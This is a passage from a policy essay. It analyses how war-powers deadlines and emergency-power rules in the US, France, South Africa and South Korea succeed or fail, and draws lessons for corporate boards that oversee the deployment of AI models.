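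By declaring the hostilities over, Trump avoided asking Congress for authorisation and didn't have to use the 30 days for withdrawal. The forces in the Gulf had the same orders after the deadline, on May 2, as they had on April 30, and the Pentagon could still pay for the operation.

On June 3 the House voted 215 to 208 for a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw from the hostilities, and on June 23 the Senate agreed by 50 to 48. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) noted that it was the first such measure to pass both houses. The White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). The administration ignored the resolution, and The Jerusalem Post's *Can a new Congress end the United States' war with Iran?* reported that legal experts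 disagreed on whether it was binding.

The result was also very close. If the two senators who didn't vote had opposed the measure, it would have tied and failed. The same votes would have had different effects under other rules. Overriding a veto of a joint resolution would have taken 282 of the 423 representatives who voted and 66 of the 98 senators, so the measure would have fallen short by 67 votes in the House and 16 in the Senate. If Trump had instead needed permission to continue the war and members had voted the same way, he would have lost in both houses, and losing in either would have ended the war.

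That June, the United States and Iran also signed a memorandum of understanding intended to end the war. It didn't last, and in July the administration told Congress military action had restarted. The new fighting started another 60-day period, on the theory that the earlier hostilities had ended in April. Even that period would have run out by the end of September.

Congress could not repeat its vote of June 23:

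- In July the House passed a second resolution as the war escalated, but the Senate rejected a similar one (Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) covers both votes).
- On September 15 the House passed a third measure, House Concurrent Resolution 93.
- On September 24 the Senate defeated a resolution by 50 votes to 49. DeCamp (2026), in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, points out that this did not cancel the one Congress had already passed.
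- On November 19 the Senate rejected House Concurrent Resolution 93 by 51 votes to 48.

The last vote came 16 days after elections in which Trump's party lost both houses of Congress, partly because of the war. Three Republicans voted to end the war, down from four in September. Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) reports both sides' arguments. Senator Tim Kaine said that the war had been illegal since it passed the 60-day limit and that dozens of American troops had died. In the House, Representative Brian Mast had defended the war as a response to decades of Iranian attacks. That is an argument for authorising the war, which the administration could have made to Congress.

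At the end of November the war continued at a lower intensity. The two sides were still exchanging strikes and peace talks had stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that the American blockade had turned back or redirected 163 commercial vessels by December 3.

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but they will still lack the votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto on their own (Anderson (2026), in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War*). Some have therefore turned to the budget, since the current funding law expires on December 11. Three Democratic senators have proposed banning spending on offensive operations against Iran unless Congress authorises them, and Congressman Pat Ryan's *NOT A DOLLAR MORE* (2026) announced a similar House amendment. At least 20 Democrats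 would rather wait until January than risk a government shutdown over the holidays (Mesa (2026), in *Democrats Resist Defunding Iran War in December Showdown*). A campaign group has also sued to have the war declared unconstitutional (Hurowitz (2026), in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*).

The deadline failed in this case even though Congress had set a clear date that everyone knew. Trump decided for himself whether the countdown was still running, and nobody had to do anything differently when it ran out. An AI company's managers could do the same by telling the board they had "ended" an unapproved trial while keeping a few large customers connected. A board's rule should therefore define the end of a deployment by something an outsider can check, such as whether any customer account can still reach the model.

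### Whether presidents hold back anyway

A law that fails to stop a war already under way can still make presidents reluctant to start one. *War and Responsibility* (Hulme, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence that Congress restrains presidents. Hulme defines a full-scale war as one in which hundreds of American combat deaths are reasonably foreseeable, and counts five American ones since 1945, in Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf, Afghanistan and Iraq. Congress formally authorised all of them except Korea, which President Truman entered in 1950. Between then and 2026, the deadliest operations that presidents began without authorisation were in Panama and Somalia, each with fewer than 25 American combat deaths.

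Hulme explains this by who gets blamed when a war fails. A president who acted against the wishes of Congress takes all the blame. Members who spoke in favour of the war will find it harder to attack the president later, and those who voted for it share the responsibility. Presidents therefore want a vote before a dangerous war, but members of Congress would usually rather not give them one, even when they support the action. In 2014 Jack Kingston, a Republican representative, described the attitude of many colleagues to bombing Islamic State as "Just bomb the place and tell us about it later".

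Hulme turns this into a formal model. A president who goes to war alone expects a payoff of

*p* − *sf* − (1 − *p*)*kf*/*β*.

*f* is the amount of force and *t* is the enemy's strength. The chance of winning, *p*, is *f*/(*f* + *t*), and winning is worth 1. The second term is the loss from fighting, which grows at a rate *s* with the force used. The third is the expected blame for losing, which grows at a rate *k* with the force used and shrinks as congressional support, *β*, rises. If Congress formally authorises the war, the third term disappears.

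With the values Hulme uses for illustration (*s* = 0.15, *k* = 0.5 and *β* = 1), the amount of force that gives the president the highest payoff is as follows:

| Enemy's strength | Force with authorisation | Force without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.40 | 1.07 |
| 1.5 | 1.66 | 0.08 |

A president facing a weak enemy does almost the same thing with or without a vote, so members of Congress gain little by voting and prefer to avoid it. A president facing a strong enemy barely fights without authorisation. If Congress cares only half as much about the aim as the president does (*β* = 0.5), the middle figure for acting alone falls from 1.07 to 0.66. The units have no meaning of their own, but the model explains how presidents can often act alone and still pay attention to Congress.

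To test this, Hulme collected speeches by congressional foreign policy leaders about nearly 200 crises since the Second World War. Coders marked each speech as for or against using force. When the United States used force, they counted only speeches made beforehand, so that members who supported the troops afterwards would not distort the scores. As a check, Hulme had a language model, GPT-3.5, label speeches from all members, and the results were similar.

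Presidents almost never entered serious combat without substantial support in Congress. The exceptions were isolated strikes and deployments without fighting, such as President Clinton's intervention in Haiti in 1994. Hulme also describes 24 cases, from Eisenhower to Trump, in which lack of support seems to have deterred a president from acting. But in 1989, members of Congress pressed President George H. W. Bush to act in Panama. The Senate set aside a proposal to authorise force but voted 99 to 1 for a statement that supported removing the country's ruler and affirmed the president's authority to act.

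This is good evidence against the idea that presidents simply ignore Congress, but some of it can be read in other ways. Presidents often persuade others to support them before they act, so some of the speeches may be a result of that persuasion. Identifying cases of deterrence also requires judging what a president would otherwise have done, and there have been only a few full-scale wars to compare.

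Hulme's findings are also about politics rather than the War Powers Resolution's deadline. The model assumes that the Resolution has no effect, and presidents began seeking authorisation for their largest wars in the 1950s, about 20 years before Congress passed it. Separate signs suggest that the Resolution influences how presidents describe their wars, though that is a small effect for a law meant to bring troops home. Trump, for example, indicated that advisers had told him to say "military operation" instead of "war" to avoid legal problems.

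The Iran war is the hardest test of Hulme's findings so far. It killed dozens of Americans, more than Panama or Somalia but fewer than the hundreds in Hulme's definition of a full-scale war. But the definition depends on how many deaths were foreseeable, and anyone planning to kill the leader of a country whose missiles could reach American bases might have expected hundreds. If so, Iran is the first full-scale war since Korea that a president started alone. If Iran doesn't count, the finding still holds, but it covers less than it seems to. Thousands of people had died in Iran by early May, and a threshold based on American combat deaths leaves presidents free to fight very destructive air wars.

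Hulme's finding about informal support fits the start of the Iran war better than what followed. In March most senators declined to end the war, which suggests they at least tolerated it, although votes are a cruder measure than Hulme's scores. By late June majorities in both houses had voted to end it, but Trump continued. Hulme notes that presidents have defied Congress late in a war before, as Nixon did by sending troops into Cambodia in 1970 and George W. Bush did by sending more troops to Iraq in 2007. But those operations were part of wars that Congress had authorised. Congressional opinion seems to restrain presidents more when they are deciding whether to start a war than when they are deciding whether to end one, and a deadline is needed mainly for the second decision.

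The war did bring a political penalty. Trump accepted that unhappiness with it had contributed to his party's defeat in November, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 71% of Americans said they wanted Congress to pass a law ending the war. Fear of blame may also help explain why he has relied on a blockade instead of returning to full-scale bombing. But a president who can't run again has less to lose from blame, and much of the punishment in November fell on other Republicans.

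The same is true of a chief executive who controls the company or plans to leave soon. Blame also works poorly when the people harmed by an AI system are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Hulme's model suggests that approval itself carries a risk, because presidents with authorisation use more force. Managers with board approval may likewise take risks they would have avoided without it. A board should approve a particular release with stated limits, so that the vote doesn't protect managers who exceed them.

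### Repairing the clock

Just Security sets out the main proposals for reform, which would define "hostilities" and other key terms, shorten the 60-day limit considerably, and automatically cut off money for an operation that passes the deadline. Bipartisan bills have contained versions of all these changes. One of them, the National Security Powers Act of 2021, would have reduced the limit to 20 days.

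Defining hostilities to include a blockade would have helped in the Iran case, because Trump could not then have claimed in his May 1 letter that hostilities were over. But the definition would have left open who applies it, and a president's lawyers could still have argued that the ships were enforcing sanctions or protecting trade.

A definition should also say what happens to the count of days if fighting stops and then restarts. By April 7, 36 of the 60 days after Trump's report had passed. If the ceasefire had only paused the count, 24 days would have remained when the fighting restarted in July, and Trump would have needed authorisation before the end of August. If it had ended the count, as the administration's theory implied, he had another 60 days. The Reagan administration also restarted the count after each clash in the Tanker War. The simplest fix is to count the total days of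 fighting against the same opponent within a year. A company's rule could count the total days on which anyone used an unapproved system, so that switching it off for a weekend wouldn't restart the 60 days.

A shorter deadline would have been harder to evade. A 20-day limit starting on March 2 would have expired on March 22, more than two weeks before the ceasefire. American aircraft were still bombing Iran then, so nobody could have claimed that the hostilities were over.

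A more general reason to keep the period short is that the reversal cost usually rises while overseers wait. Suppose a system's expected harm exceeds its benefit by 40, as in the earlier example, and reversing the launch would cost 10 on the first day and 5 more with each week of use. Overseers who vote after 20 days face a reversal cost of about 24, so they end the deployment. After 60 days the cost is about 53, so they vote to let it continue, even though they never wanted it and the rule requires their approval. With these figures, the reversal cost equals the net harm after six weeks, so a longer deadline could lead overseers to keep a system they would have rejected earlier.

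More precisely, if *R*₀ is the reversal cost on the first day and *g* is its weekly growth, a clock of *w* weeks protects the overseers' choice only if

*R*₀ + *gw* < *H* − *B*.

Insiders will know more than overseers about how fast customers come to depend on a product, so overseers should choose a shorter deadline when in doubt. Publishing the deadline may also slow the growth of that dependence, since customers who know a trial could end after 20 days are less likely to build their business on it.

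The Korean War shows how hard it is to judge such votes afterwards. Waxman describes how Congress passed emergency funding and extended the draft once American troops were already fighting there on a large scale, which looks like approval given under pressure because the war was already under way. But Hulme reports that members of both parties had supported the intervention from the start and that congressional leaders repeatedly told Truman not to bother with a vote, so Congress might have approved the war on the first day too.

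Critics can object that a shorter clock gives Congress less time to find out what is happening, and that an enemy who knows the date may hold out until then. A president might also use more force early to finish in time. These objections are serious in a war. They are weaker for a product trial, where no enemy is waiting for the deadline, although a company might still rush to sign up users before the board votes.

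The automatic loss of funds is meant to prevent a repeat of May 1, when nothing changed. If funding ended when the legal authority did, a president who wanted to continue would have to go to Congress, and members who wanted to avoid voting would have to choose. But the money would stop only if someone accepted that hostilities were still going on. Under Trump's reading of the ceasefire, the Pentagon would have kept spending. The cut-off therefore depends on a clear definition of hostilities and on someone outside the administration who can apply it. Some reformers want the courts to do this, but courts have so far mostly stayed out of such disputes.

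A cut-off could also leave troops in danger, so any workable version would have to include funding for their defence and withdrawal. These exceptions give the president's lawyers more to argue about, because almost any operation can be described as protecting the forces that carry it out. Some lawyers also think strict limits on the president's use of force are unconstitutional.

Waxman doubts that such ambitious reforms are needed. He argues that Congress already restrains presidents through political pressure before and during a war, so strong legal limits would change less than their supporters expect. He would have Congress hold better hearings, give its committees more resources and pay more attention to military strategy well before a crisis. He also sees some merit in requiring members to take nonbinding votes on interventions. The Iran war has weakened the argument he made in March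 2024. Political pressure in 2026 was about as strong as it ever gets, and it had not ended the war after nine months. His advice about early scrutiny is still sound, and a board that follows a model's development from the start will need less time to decide about its launch.

Forcing Congress to choose might also produce bad approvals. Members who are afraid of cutting off troops could pass a broad authorisation, and presidents have interpreted such authorisations very broadly. Waxman notes that the executive branch has applied the 2001 law against those responsible for the September 11 attacks to groups that did not exist at the time. When the bombing of Kosovo passed 60 days in 1999, the Justice Department even reasoned that Congress had approved it by paying for it, although under the Resolution funding alone does not count as approval. A company's management could likewise claim that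 the board approved a project by passing the annual budget that included it. The rule should require a vote that names the system and says that its purpose is to approve the deployment.

These reforms need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Just Security considers them unlikely while Trump is in office. Congress overrode Nixon's veto in 1973, when he was weak and the Vietnam War had discredited presidential promises. A board can usually change the rules for launches without its chief executive's consent, but the change will be much easier to make when no launch is pending.

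The strongest objection to an automatic cut-off, that it could leave soldiers in danger, does not apply to companies switching off an AI model. Switching one off might still leave a hospital without a tool that its doctors use every day. An equivalent of the Resolution's 30-day withdrawal period would deal with this, if the company could use the time only to move existing users to something else and could not accept new ones.

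## Allowing emergency action without losing control of it

Suppose attackers start using a flaw in a company's AI model to break into hospital computers. The company has a corrected version ready, but its rules give the board three weeks to review any new version before launch. Management will probably launch the correction anyway, and most directors will be relieved. But after breaking the rule once for a good reason, managers will find it easier to break it again for a worse one.

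A procedure therefore needs an exception for emergencies. Insiders who expect a refusal will also try to use that exception first, since they usually know the facts before the overseers do and can decide what to call an emergency. Constitutional lawyers have long debated how to permit fast action without letting executives bypass every other rule.

### Short emergencies that need growing support

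After the September 11 attacks, Ackerman (2004) proposed a timetable for emergency powers in *The Emergency Constitution*. The president could declare an emergency alone, but only for a week or so, until Congress could meet and vote. A majority could then approve it for about two months, and each renewal would need more votes than the last.

| Stage | Support needed | US House of Representatives | Board of nine |
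|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, for about a week | None | None | None |
| First approval | Majority | 218 of 435 | 5 |
| First renewal | 60% | 261 | 6 |
| Second renewal | 70% | 305 | 7 |
| Every later renewal | 80% | 348 | 8 |

As the thresholds rise, people who doubt that the emergency is continuing gain more power. By the last stage, two of nine directors can end the emergency powers. Critics can object that a small minority could cut off powers that a real crisis still requires. Ackerman answers that a threat lasting many months leaves time to pass an ordinary law. This answer is even stronger for a company, because its normal three-week review would finish long before the first renewal.

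France's recent state of emergency is a rough test. President Hollande declared it on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, and only parliament could extend it beyond 12 days. The National Assembly extended it six times.

| Vote | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 551 | 6 | 98.9% |
| February 2016 | 212 | 31 | 87.2% |
| May 2016 | 46 | 20 | 69.7% |
| July 2016, after the attack in Nice | 489 | 26 | 95.0% |
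| December 2016 | 288 | 32 | 90.0% |
| July 2017 | 137 | 13 | 91.3% |

On these figures, the emergency would have missed Ackerman's thresholds only once, in May 2016, and by a fraction of a percentage point. But if the rule had counted all 577 members of the Assembly instead of those who voted, the emergency would have failed in February 2016, because the 212 votes in favour were only 37% of the membership. This doesn't prove that the emergency would have ended, since more members would have turned up if their absence had counted against the government. But it suggests that whether a rule counts members or votes can matter more than whether it requires 60% or 80%.

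South Africa's 1996 constitution has a simpler version of rising majorities. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly, after a public debate, extends it for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and any later one needs 60% of them. Any competent court may decide whether the declaration was valid. The drafters had good reason to be strict, since the apartheid government had ruled under states of emergency for much of the late 1980s.

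No government had used the clause before Covid-19, and the government didn't use it then either. Instead, it relied on the Disaster Management Act of 2002, which lets a minister declare a state of disaster for three months and then extend it a month at a time by publishing a notice. The state of disaster lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. During it, ministers imposed a curfew and at times banned the sale of alcohol and tobacco, and parliament never had to vote on an extension.

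The government had a respectable reason for this choice, because a state of disaster does not allow it to suspend constitutional rights. The courts also kept working, and one ruled the tobacco ban unlawful. Still, the 60% rule has never had a real test, because ministers had an easier power available. If a company requires six of its nine directors to renew an emergency launch but lets an engineer release a "security update" without approval, it should expect staff to label emergency launches as security updates.

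### Breaking the rule openly, or relying on politics

In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) worried that emergency powers tend to spread into ordinary law. He suggested leaving the law as it is and accepting that officials will sometimes have to break it. They must then say openly what they did and ask the public, usually through the legislature, to approve it afterwards. If the public refuses, the officials may face dismissal, lawsuits or prison. Gross deliberately leaves them unsure of forgiveness so that they will break the law only when they think the danger justifies the risk to themselves.

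President Lincoln came close to this in 1861. When the Civil War began, he enlarged the army and allowed the military to hold people without trial. In July he told Congress that he had acted on what looked like public necessity and trusted it to ratify his actions. Congress approved his army and militia orders that August but did not pass a law on detention until 1863, so its approval was not automatic.

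Gross's method fails when officials keep quiet, and they have a strong reason to do so if they don't expect to be forgiven. From 2001, President George W. Bush had the National Security Agency listen to some Americans' international calls without the warrants that a 1978 law required. The public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in December 2005, and the administration then argued that the programme had been legal all along.

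Approval afterwards also has a weakness, which is that the action may be impossible to undo by then. By July 1861, for example, Congress could hardly have sent the new soldiers home. Gross's method still lets overseers punish the official in such cases, as a board might dismiss a manager who had known about the hospital flaw for a month.

In *The Executive Unbound*, Posner and Vermeule (2011) doubt that legal limits hold in a crisis. Legislators lack the information and speed to manage one, so they hand broad powers to the executive. Judges don't want to be blamed for a disaster, so they defer to the executive until the danger has passed. Posner and Vermeule believe politics restrains presidents instead. A president needs the public's trust to get anything done, and may accept outside inspectors or appoint political opponents to earn it.

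The Iran war fits only the first half of this argument, because neither the 60-day limit nor political pressure ended it. Courts also matter more than the argument implies, since the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026 while he was still in office and defending them.

For a company, relying on politics would mean relying on managers' fear for their reputation. That fear may restrain managers who need customers' trust, but it does little about a risk that customers can't see. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, the small change in the model's honesty that stopped the release might never have become a scandal.

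### The American emergencies that don't end

Many constitutions give the head of state emergency powers directly. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, points out that American presidents get theirs mainly from Congress. Congress has passed more than 130 provisions that a president can use once a national emergency exists. At the hearing *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2024), former Senate aide Satya Thallam compared an emergency declaration to a key that opens a vault full of tools. The tools include powers to freeze people's assets and take over communications facilities.

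In the early 1970s, a Senate committee studying the effects of ending the national emergency President Truman had declared in 1950 discovered that three others were also in force. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which contained three safeguards: an emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress could end it at any time by concurrent resolution, and each house would meet every six months to consider whether to end it.

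None of these has worked as Congress planned. After *Chadha*, Congress had to replace the concurrent resolution with a joint one, which the president can veto, so an emergency now continues unless Congress passes a resolution to end it and the president signs it or Congress overrides the veto. To renew an emergency, the president only has to publish a notice and send it to Congress.

The six-monthly review has become optional. The Act says that each house "shall meet to consider a vote", but the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) explains that Congress seems to read this as allowing a vote but not requiring one. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chair, Frank Church, had helped to write the Act, carried out the review twice in 1980 for the emergency President Carter had declared over Iran. The Congressional Research Service found no public record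 of another discussion about ending an emergency before 2005.

Meanwhile, national emergencies have accumulated. There were 34 in force in 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"*, and 43 by the time of the 2024 hearing. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026, at least 47 of which were still in force. President Carter declared the oldest on November 14, 1979. Most of the rest are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals, which may be good policy but are hardly sudden.

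The list also shows how little attention the expiry date gets. A 1995 emergency over Iranian oil technically lapsed in 2018 because its renewal came two months late, yet presidents have kept renewing it. Nobody seems to have ended or renewed the 2009 emergency over swine flu. *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported that on November 5, 2026, the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds, and that day's official record carried four more renewals.

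New declarations have also become more frequent. From 1981 to January 2025, presidents averaged about seven per four-year term, according to The Spokesman-Review (2025). Trump made 11 in roughly the first year of his second term. One was a "national energy emergency", which he declared on his first day back in office and renewed in January 2026. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, argues that it was a pretext, because the administration used it to keep coal plants open while blocking wind farms that would have added supply. Diamond works for an environmental law group, and the administration could reply that it wanted power that doesn't depend on the weather. Even so, a government that believed it was dangerously short of electricity would be unlikely to block so much new supply.

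### Forcing a vote under the Act

The Act gives Congress a fast track for ending an emergency. A committee has 15 days to report a resolution, and the full house then has three days to vote. The other house then follows the same steps, so a resolution could pass both houses in 36 days, or 48 if they first had to agree on a common text. There is no penalty for missing these deadlines, and both houses have usually scheduled their votes in other ways.

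The threat of a vote can still end an emergency measure. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush used an emergency to suspend a law on builders' wages in the disaster area. Representative George Miller introduced a resolution to end the suspension. Bush reinstated the law before the House voted, probably because enough of his own party wanted it back.

Congress first voted on ending an emergency in 2019, after Trump declared one to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* (Dayton, 2023) sets out the votes up to 2023.

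| Emergency | Senate | House | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern border, early 2019 | 59–41 | Passed | Trump vetoed it, and the House failed to override him |
| Southern border, autumn 2019 | 54–41 | 236–174 | Trump vetoed it, and the Senate failed to override him |
| Covid-19, March 2022 | 48–47 | No vote | Emergency continued |
| Covid-19, November 2022 | 61–37 | No vote | Emergency continued |
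| Covid-19, early 2023 | 68–23 | 229–197 | President Biden signed it on April 10, 2023 |

Dayton notes that under the Act as Congress originally wrote it, the border emergency would have ended on March 14, 2019, when the Senate passed the first resolution to end it. It lasted until Biden took office in January 2021. The government spent those 22 months building the wall, so ending the emergency could then save only the money that was left.

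Congress's single success brought the end of the Covid emergency forward by only a month, because the Biden administration had already announced that it would end the emergency on May 11, 2023.

In 2025 the Senate voted four times to end emergencies that Trump had used to impose tariffs. The House majority avoided a vote by passing a rule in March 2025 that no remaining day of that year's session would count as a "calendar day" for a resolution on the first of these emergencies. The 15 days needed to force a vote could therefore never elapse. The House later did the same for resolutions on other emergencies. When the leadership tried to extend the arrangement in February 2026, enough Republicans refused that the attempt was defeated, and the House promptly voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada.

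That vote shows that the delay mattered, because a majority supported ending the emergency once members had to choose. Under a disapproval rule, a leader who controls the agenda can protect the executive just by preventing a vote. Preventing a vote would achieve much less under an approval rule.

Diamond explains that courts often treat the declaration of an emergency as a political question outside their competence. They are more willing to decide whether a particular law allows the president's action. But some laws require only that an emergency exists, which leaves a judge with almost no standard for judging the action.

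### Six hours in South Korea

South Korea's constitution has a disapproval rule that the president can't veto. The president may declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency and must notify the National Assembly without delay. If a majority of all its members (151 of 300) asks for martial law to end, the president "shall comply".

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the evening of December 3, 2024. His party was in a minority in the Assembly, and he accused the opposition of paralysing the government by impeaching officials and cutting the budget. (Times are local, and some are approximate.)

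- **10:27 p.m.** Yoon announces martial law on live television. Police soon start closing the Assembly's gates.
- **11:00 p.m.** A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbs over the fence. So does the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, who broadcasts it from his phone and asks the public to come.
- **11:07 p.m.** Police let members in after checking their identity, then close the gates again half an hour later. Others climb over or get help from the growing crowd.
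- **11:48 p.m.** Helicopters begin landing special forces in the grounds.
- **12:33 a.m.** Soldiers break windows and enter the main building. Staff block the corridors with furniture and spray fire extinguishers.
- **12:47 a.m.** Woo opens the session. Members shout at him to hurry, but he waits for the formal text so that nobody can dispute the vote later.
- **1:01 a.m.** All 190 members present vote to end martial law. Eighteen belong to Yoon's own party. Troops start to withdraw soon afterwards.
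- **4:27 a.m.** Yoon announces that he will comply, and the cabinet approves it within minutes.

The Assembly voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it, and he lifted it nearly three and a half hours later. On December 14 the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85. A first attempt failed a week earlier because most of his party stayed away. The Constitutional Court removed him unanimously on April 4, 2025. It found that there had been no emergency that met the constitution's requirements, that he had not notified the Assembly, and that he had sent troops to stop it from voting. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

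This is the best evidence that a legal limit can hold against an executive who is already acting. Posner and Vermeule could reply that politics, not the law, stopped Yoon, since he was unpopular, thousands of people came out at midnight and many soldiers were visibly reluctant. All of that helped, but the soldiers and officials also needed to know when they could stop obeying. The constitution set a vote threshold that everyone could check, and the Assembly reached it at a time known to the minute. The US Congress's vote on Iran in June 2026 did not give commanders that certainty.

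The vote was closer than 190 to 0 suggests. If police had kept out 40 more members, only 150 would have been present, one too few to lift martial law. A disapproval rule gives an executive a reason to stop overseers from meeting. If martial law had lapsed after a day without the Assembly's approval, Yoon would have gained nothing by locking the gates. In 2025 the Assembly changed the martial law statute to forbid anyone from obstructing members as they enter and to keep soldiers and police out unless the speaker allows them in. This is a sensible repair, but it relies on the police obeying the new law when a president tells them not to.

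### What happens across many countries

About nine in ten constitutions now have rules for emergencies. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, asked whether such rules help governments cope with disasters. They scored constitutions on how easily the executive can declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gains. They compared these scores with each country's deaths from natural disasters, adjusting for the severity of each disaster.

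Bjørnskov and Voigt found that disasters killed more people in countries that gave the executive more emergency powers, the opposite of what we would expect if those powers saved lives. They also found that basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. The result surprised them, and they thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their power.

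Another explanation is that countries with weak institutions may both give their leaders sweeping powers and run poor rescue services, in which case the powers didn't cause the deaths. Researchers can adjust for income and type of government, but they can't assign constitutions at random. The study is better evidence that broad powers are unnecessary than that they cause deaths.

Lührmann and Rooney (2021), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if the ordinary annual risk were 4%, the risk during an emergency would be 7%, and most emergencies would still do no lasting damage. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a coup attempt or an uprising can both lead to an emergency and weaken a democracy.

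The political scientist Tom Ginsburg studied war instead of domestic emergencies. In *War and Constitutional Design* (2013), he combined data on national constitutions since 1789 with records of military disputes between states. About a quarter of constitutions let the legislature declare war, and another 38% give it some part in approving a declaration or a deployment. Ginsburg found that states whose legislatures take part in the decision are less likely to use force abroad. This agrees with Hulme's finding that American presidents hesitate to start large wars without support in Congress. Ginsburg's finding doesn't show whether states should have fought the wars they avoided.

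All three studies measure what constitutions say or whether an emergency was formally in force. They would classify South Africa during the pandemic as having strict constitutional rules and no emergency, although its people lived under a curfew. None compares time limits on emergencies, so a board can't use them to choose between a limit of three days and one of thirty.

### Bills that would make emergencies lapse

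The main proposals in Congress would amend the National Emergencies Act so that emergencies need Congress's approval to continue. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, first introduced in 2019, and the similar REPUBLIC Act of 2024, a new emergency would end after 30 days unless both houses voted to continue it. An approved emergency would end after a year unless they voted again. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, adds that the president would have to report every six months on what the government had done, and that existing emergencies would need the same yearly approval.

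A stricter bill came from Representative Steve Cohen in June 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025) would end an emergency after 20 days on which Congress is sitting. Several of its other clauses address ways around such a deadline:

- A president who doesn't get approval could not declare another emergency over substantially the same circumstances for the rest of that term.
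- The president could use emergency powers only to deal with the emergency in question.
- No emergency could fund a project for which Congress had already refused money, as it had with the border wall.
- When an emergency ended, unspent money would return to its original purpose and contracts made under the emergency would end.

The clause on contracts would stop a president from making an emergency permanent by signing long agreements in its first week. Builders would know their contracts might last only a few weeks, so they would charge more or wait for the vote, as companies do when a merger still needs clearance.

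Counting only the days when Congress sits is a weakness, because an emergency that began just before the summer break could run for months before the twentieth such day. Drafters often count this way so that a deadline can't pass while members are away. This makes sense if an emergency continues until Congress votes to end it. It isn't needed if the emergency ends without congressional approval, because a president who needs that approval can call Congress back. A limit of 30 ordinary days would be simpler and harder to manipulate.

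The bills would also create a lot of work. Under Cohen's bill, the Senate could spend up to 14 hours on each approval, including the debate on whether to take it up. For 47 emergencies, that is 658 hours a year, or more than sixteen 40-hour weeks. The bill lets one resolution approve several emergencies together, which solves the time problem but makes it easy to hide a doubtful emergency among forty routine sanctions.

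Sponsors of the ARTICLE ONE Act dealt with this by exempting most emergencies, those that rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most sanctions. A Senate committee approved the bill with that exemption in July 2019. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that supports reform, says IEEPA raises special issues that need separate legislation. The exemption won votes, but it would also have covered the 2025 tariff emergencies, which relied on IEEPA.

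Despite support from both parties, none of these bills has become law. In October 2019, nine Republican and six Democratic senators asked their leaders for time to debate the reform on the Senate floor. Supporters later offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but it never got a vote. Dayton observes that members tend to complain about emergency powers when the other party's president uses them. At that point, members of the president's party can block a bill, and after the next election the two parties often swap positions.

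The other obstacle is a veto. Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his powers, and a president of either party would have the same motive. A new version of the *Article One Act*, dated June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives), faces the same problem. After the November elections, Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress to take the opportunity to begin passing limits. The proposal combines short expiry periods and approval by Congress with closer review by the courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Its best chance may be a bill that takes effect only after the next presidential election, because neither party yet knows who will hold the office then.

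A board can limit its chief executive without facing a veto, but it can be just as slow to do so if it likes the executive. It should therefore write its emergency clause before it has a particular emergency or executive in mind.

### Writing the clause

The person who declares an emergency should not be the person who wants the launch. A chief executive who can declare an emergency alone has the same advantage as an American president, who can also do so alone. In the hospital example, the head of security could declare it together with a director who is on call that week. They should write down what has happened, which system they want to deploy, and why the normal review would come too late. This would take ten minutes and give overseers a record to check afterwards.

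The clause should then limit what insiders may do before anyone approves it. They may release the correction to the people at risk, restrict the system or switch it off, but they may not add unrelated features, sign long contracts or launch something that overseers have already refused. An emergency should never justify publishing a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can keep using them after the emergency permission expires.

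An emergency launch should lapse unless overseers approve it, and the deadline should allow only as much time as they need to meet. Ackerman allowed Congress about a week. Directors can meet by video within a day, so 72 hours is generous. In the earlier example, where the reversal cost started at 10 and grew by 5 a week, it would be about 12 after three days, far below the net harm of 40. The 72 hours should include weekends and holidays, and insiders should not be able to restart the clock by declaring a new emergency over the same flaw.

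The clause also has to define what lapsing means. Until the overseers decide, the company should take the affected service offline or keep the correction running only for existing users, because returning to the previous version of the model would let the attackers exploit the flaw again. Without such a rule, managers can tell the board on Wednesday that it must either approve everything they did or put the hospitals in danger again.

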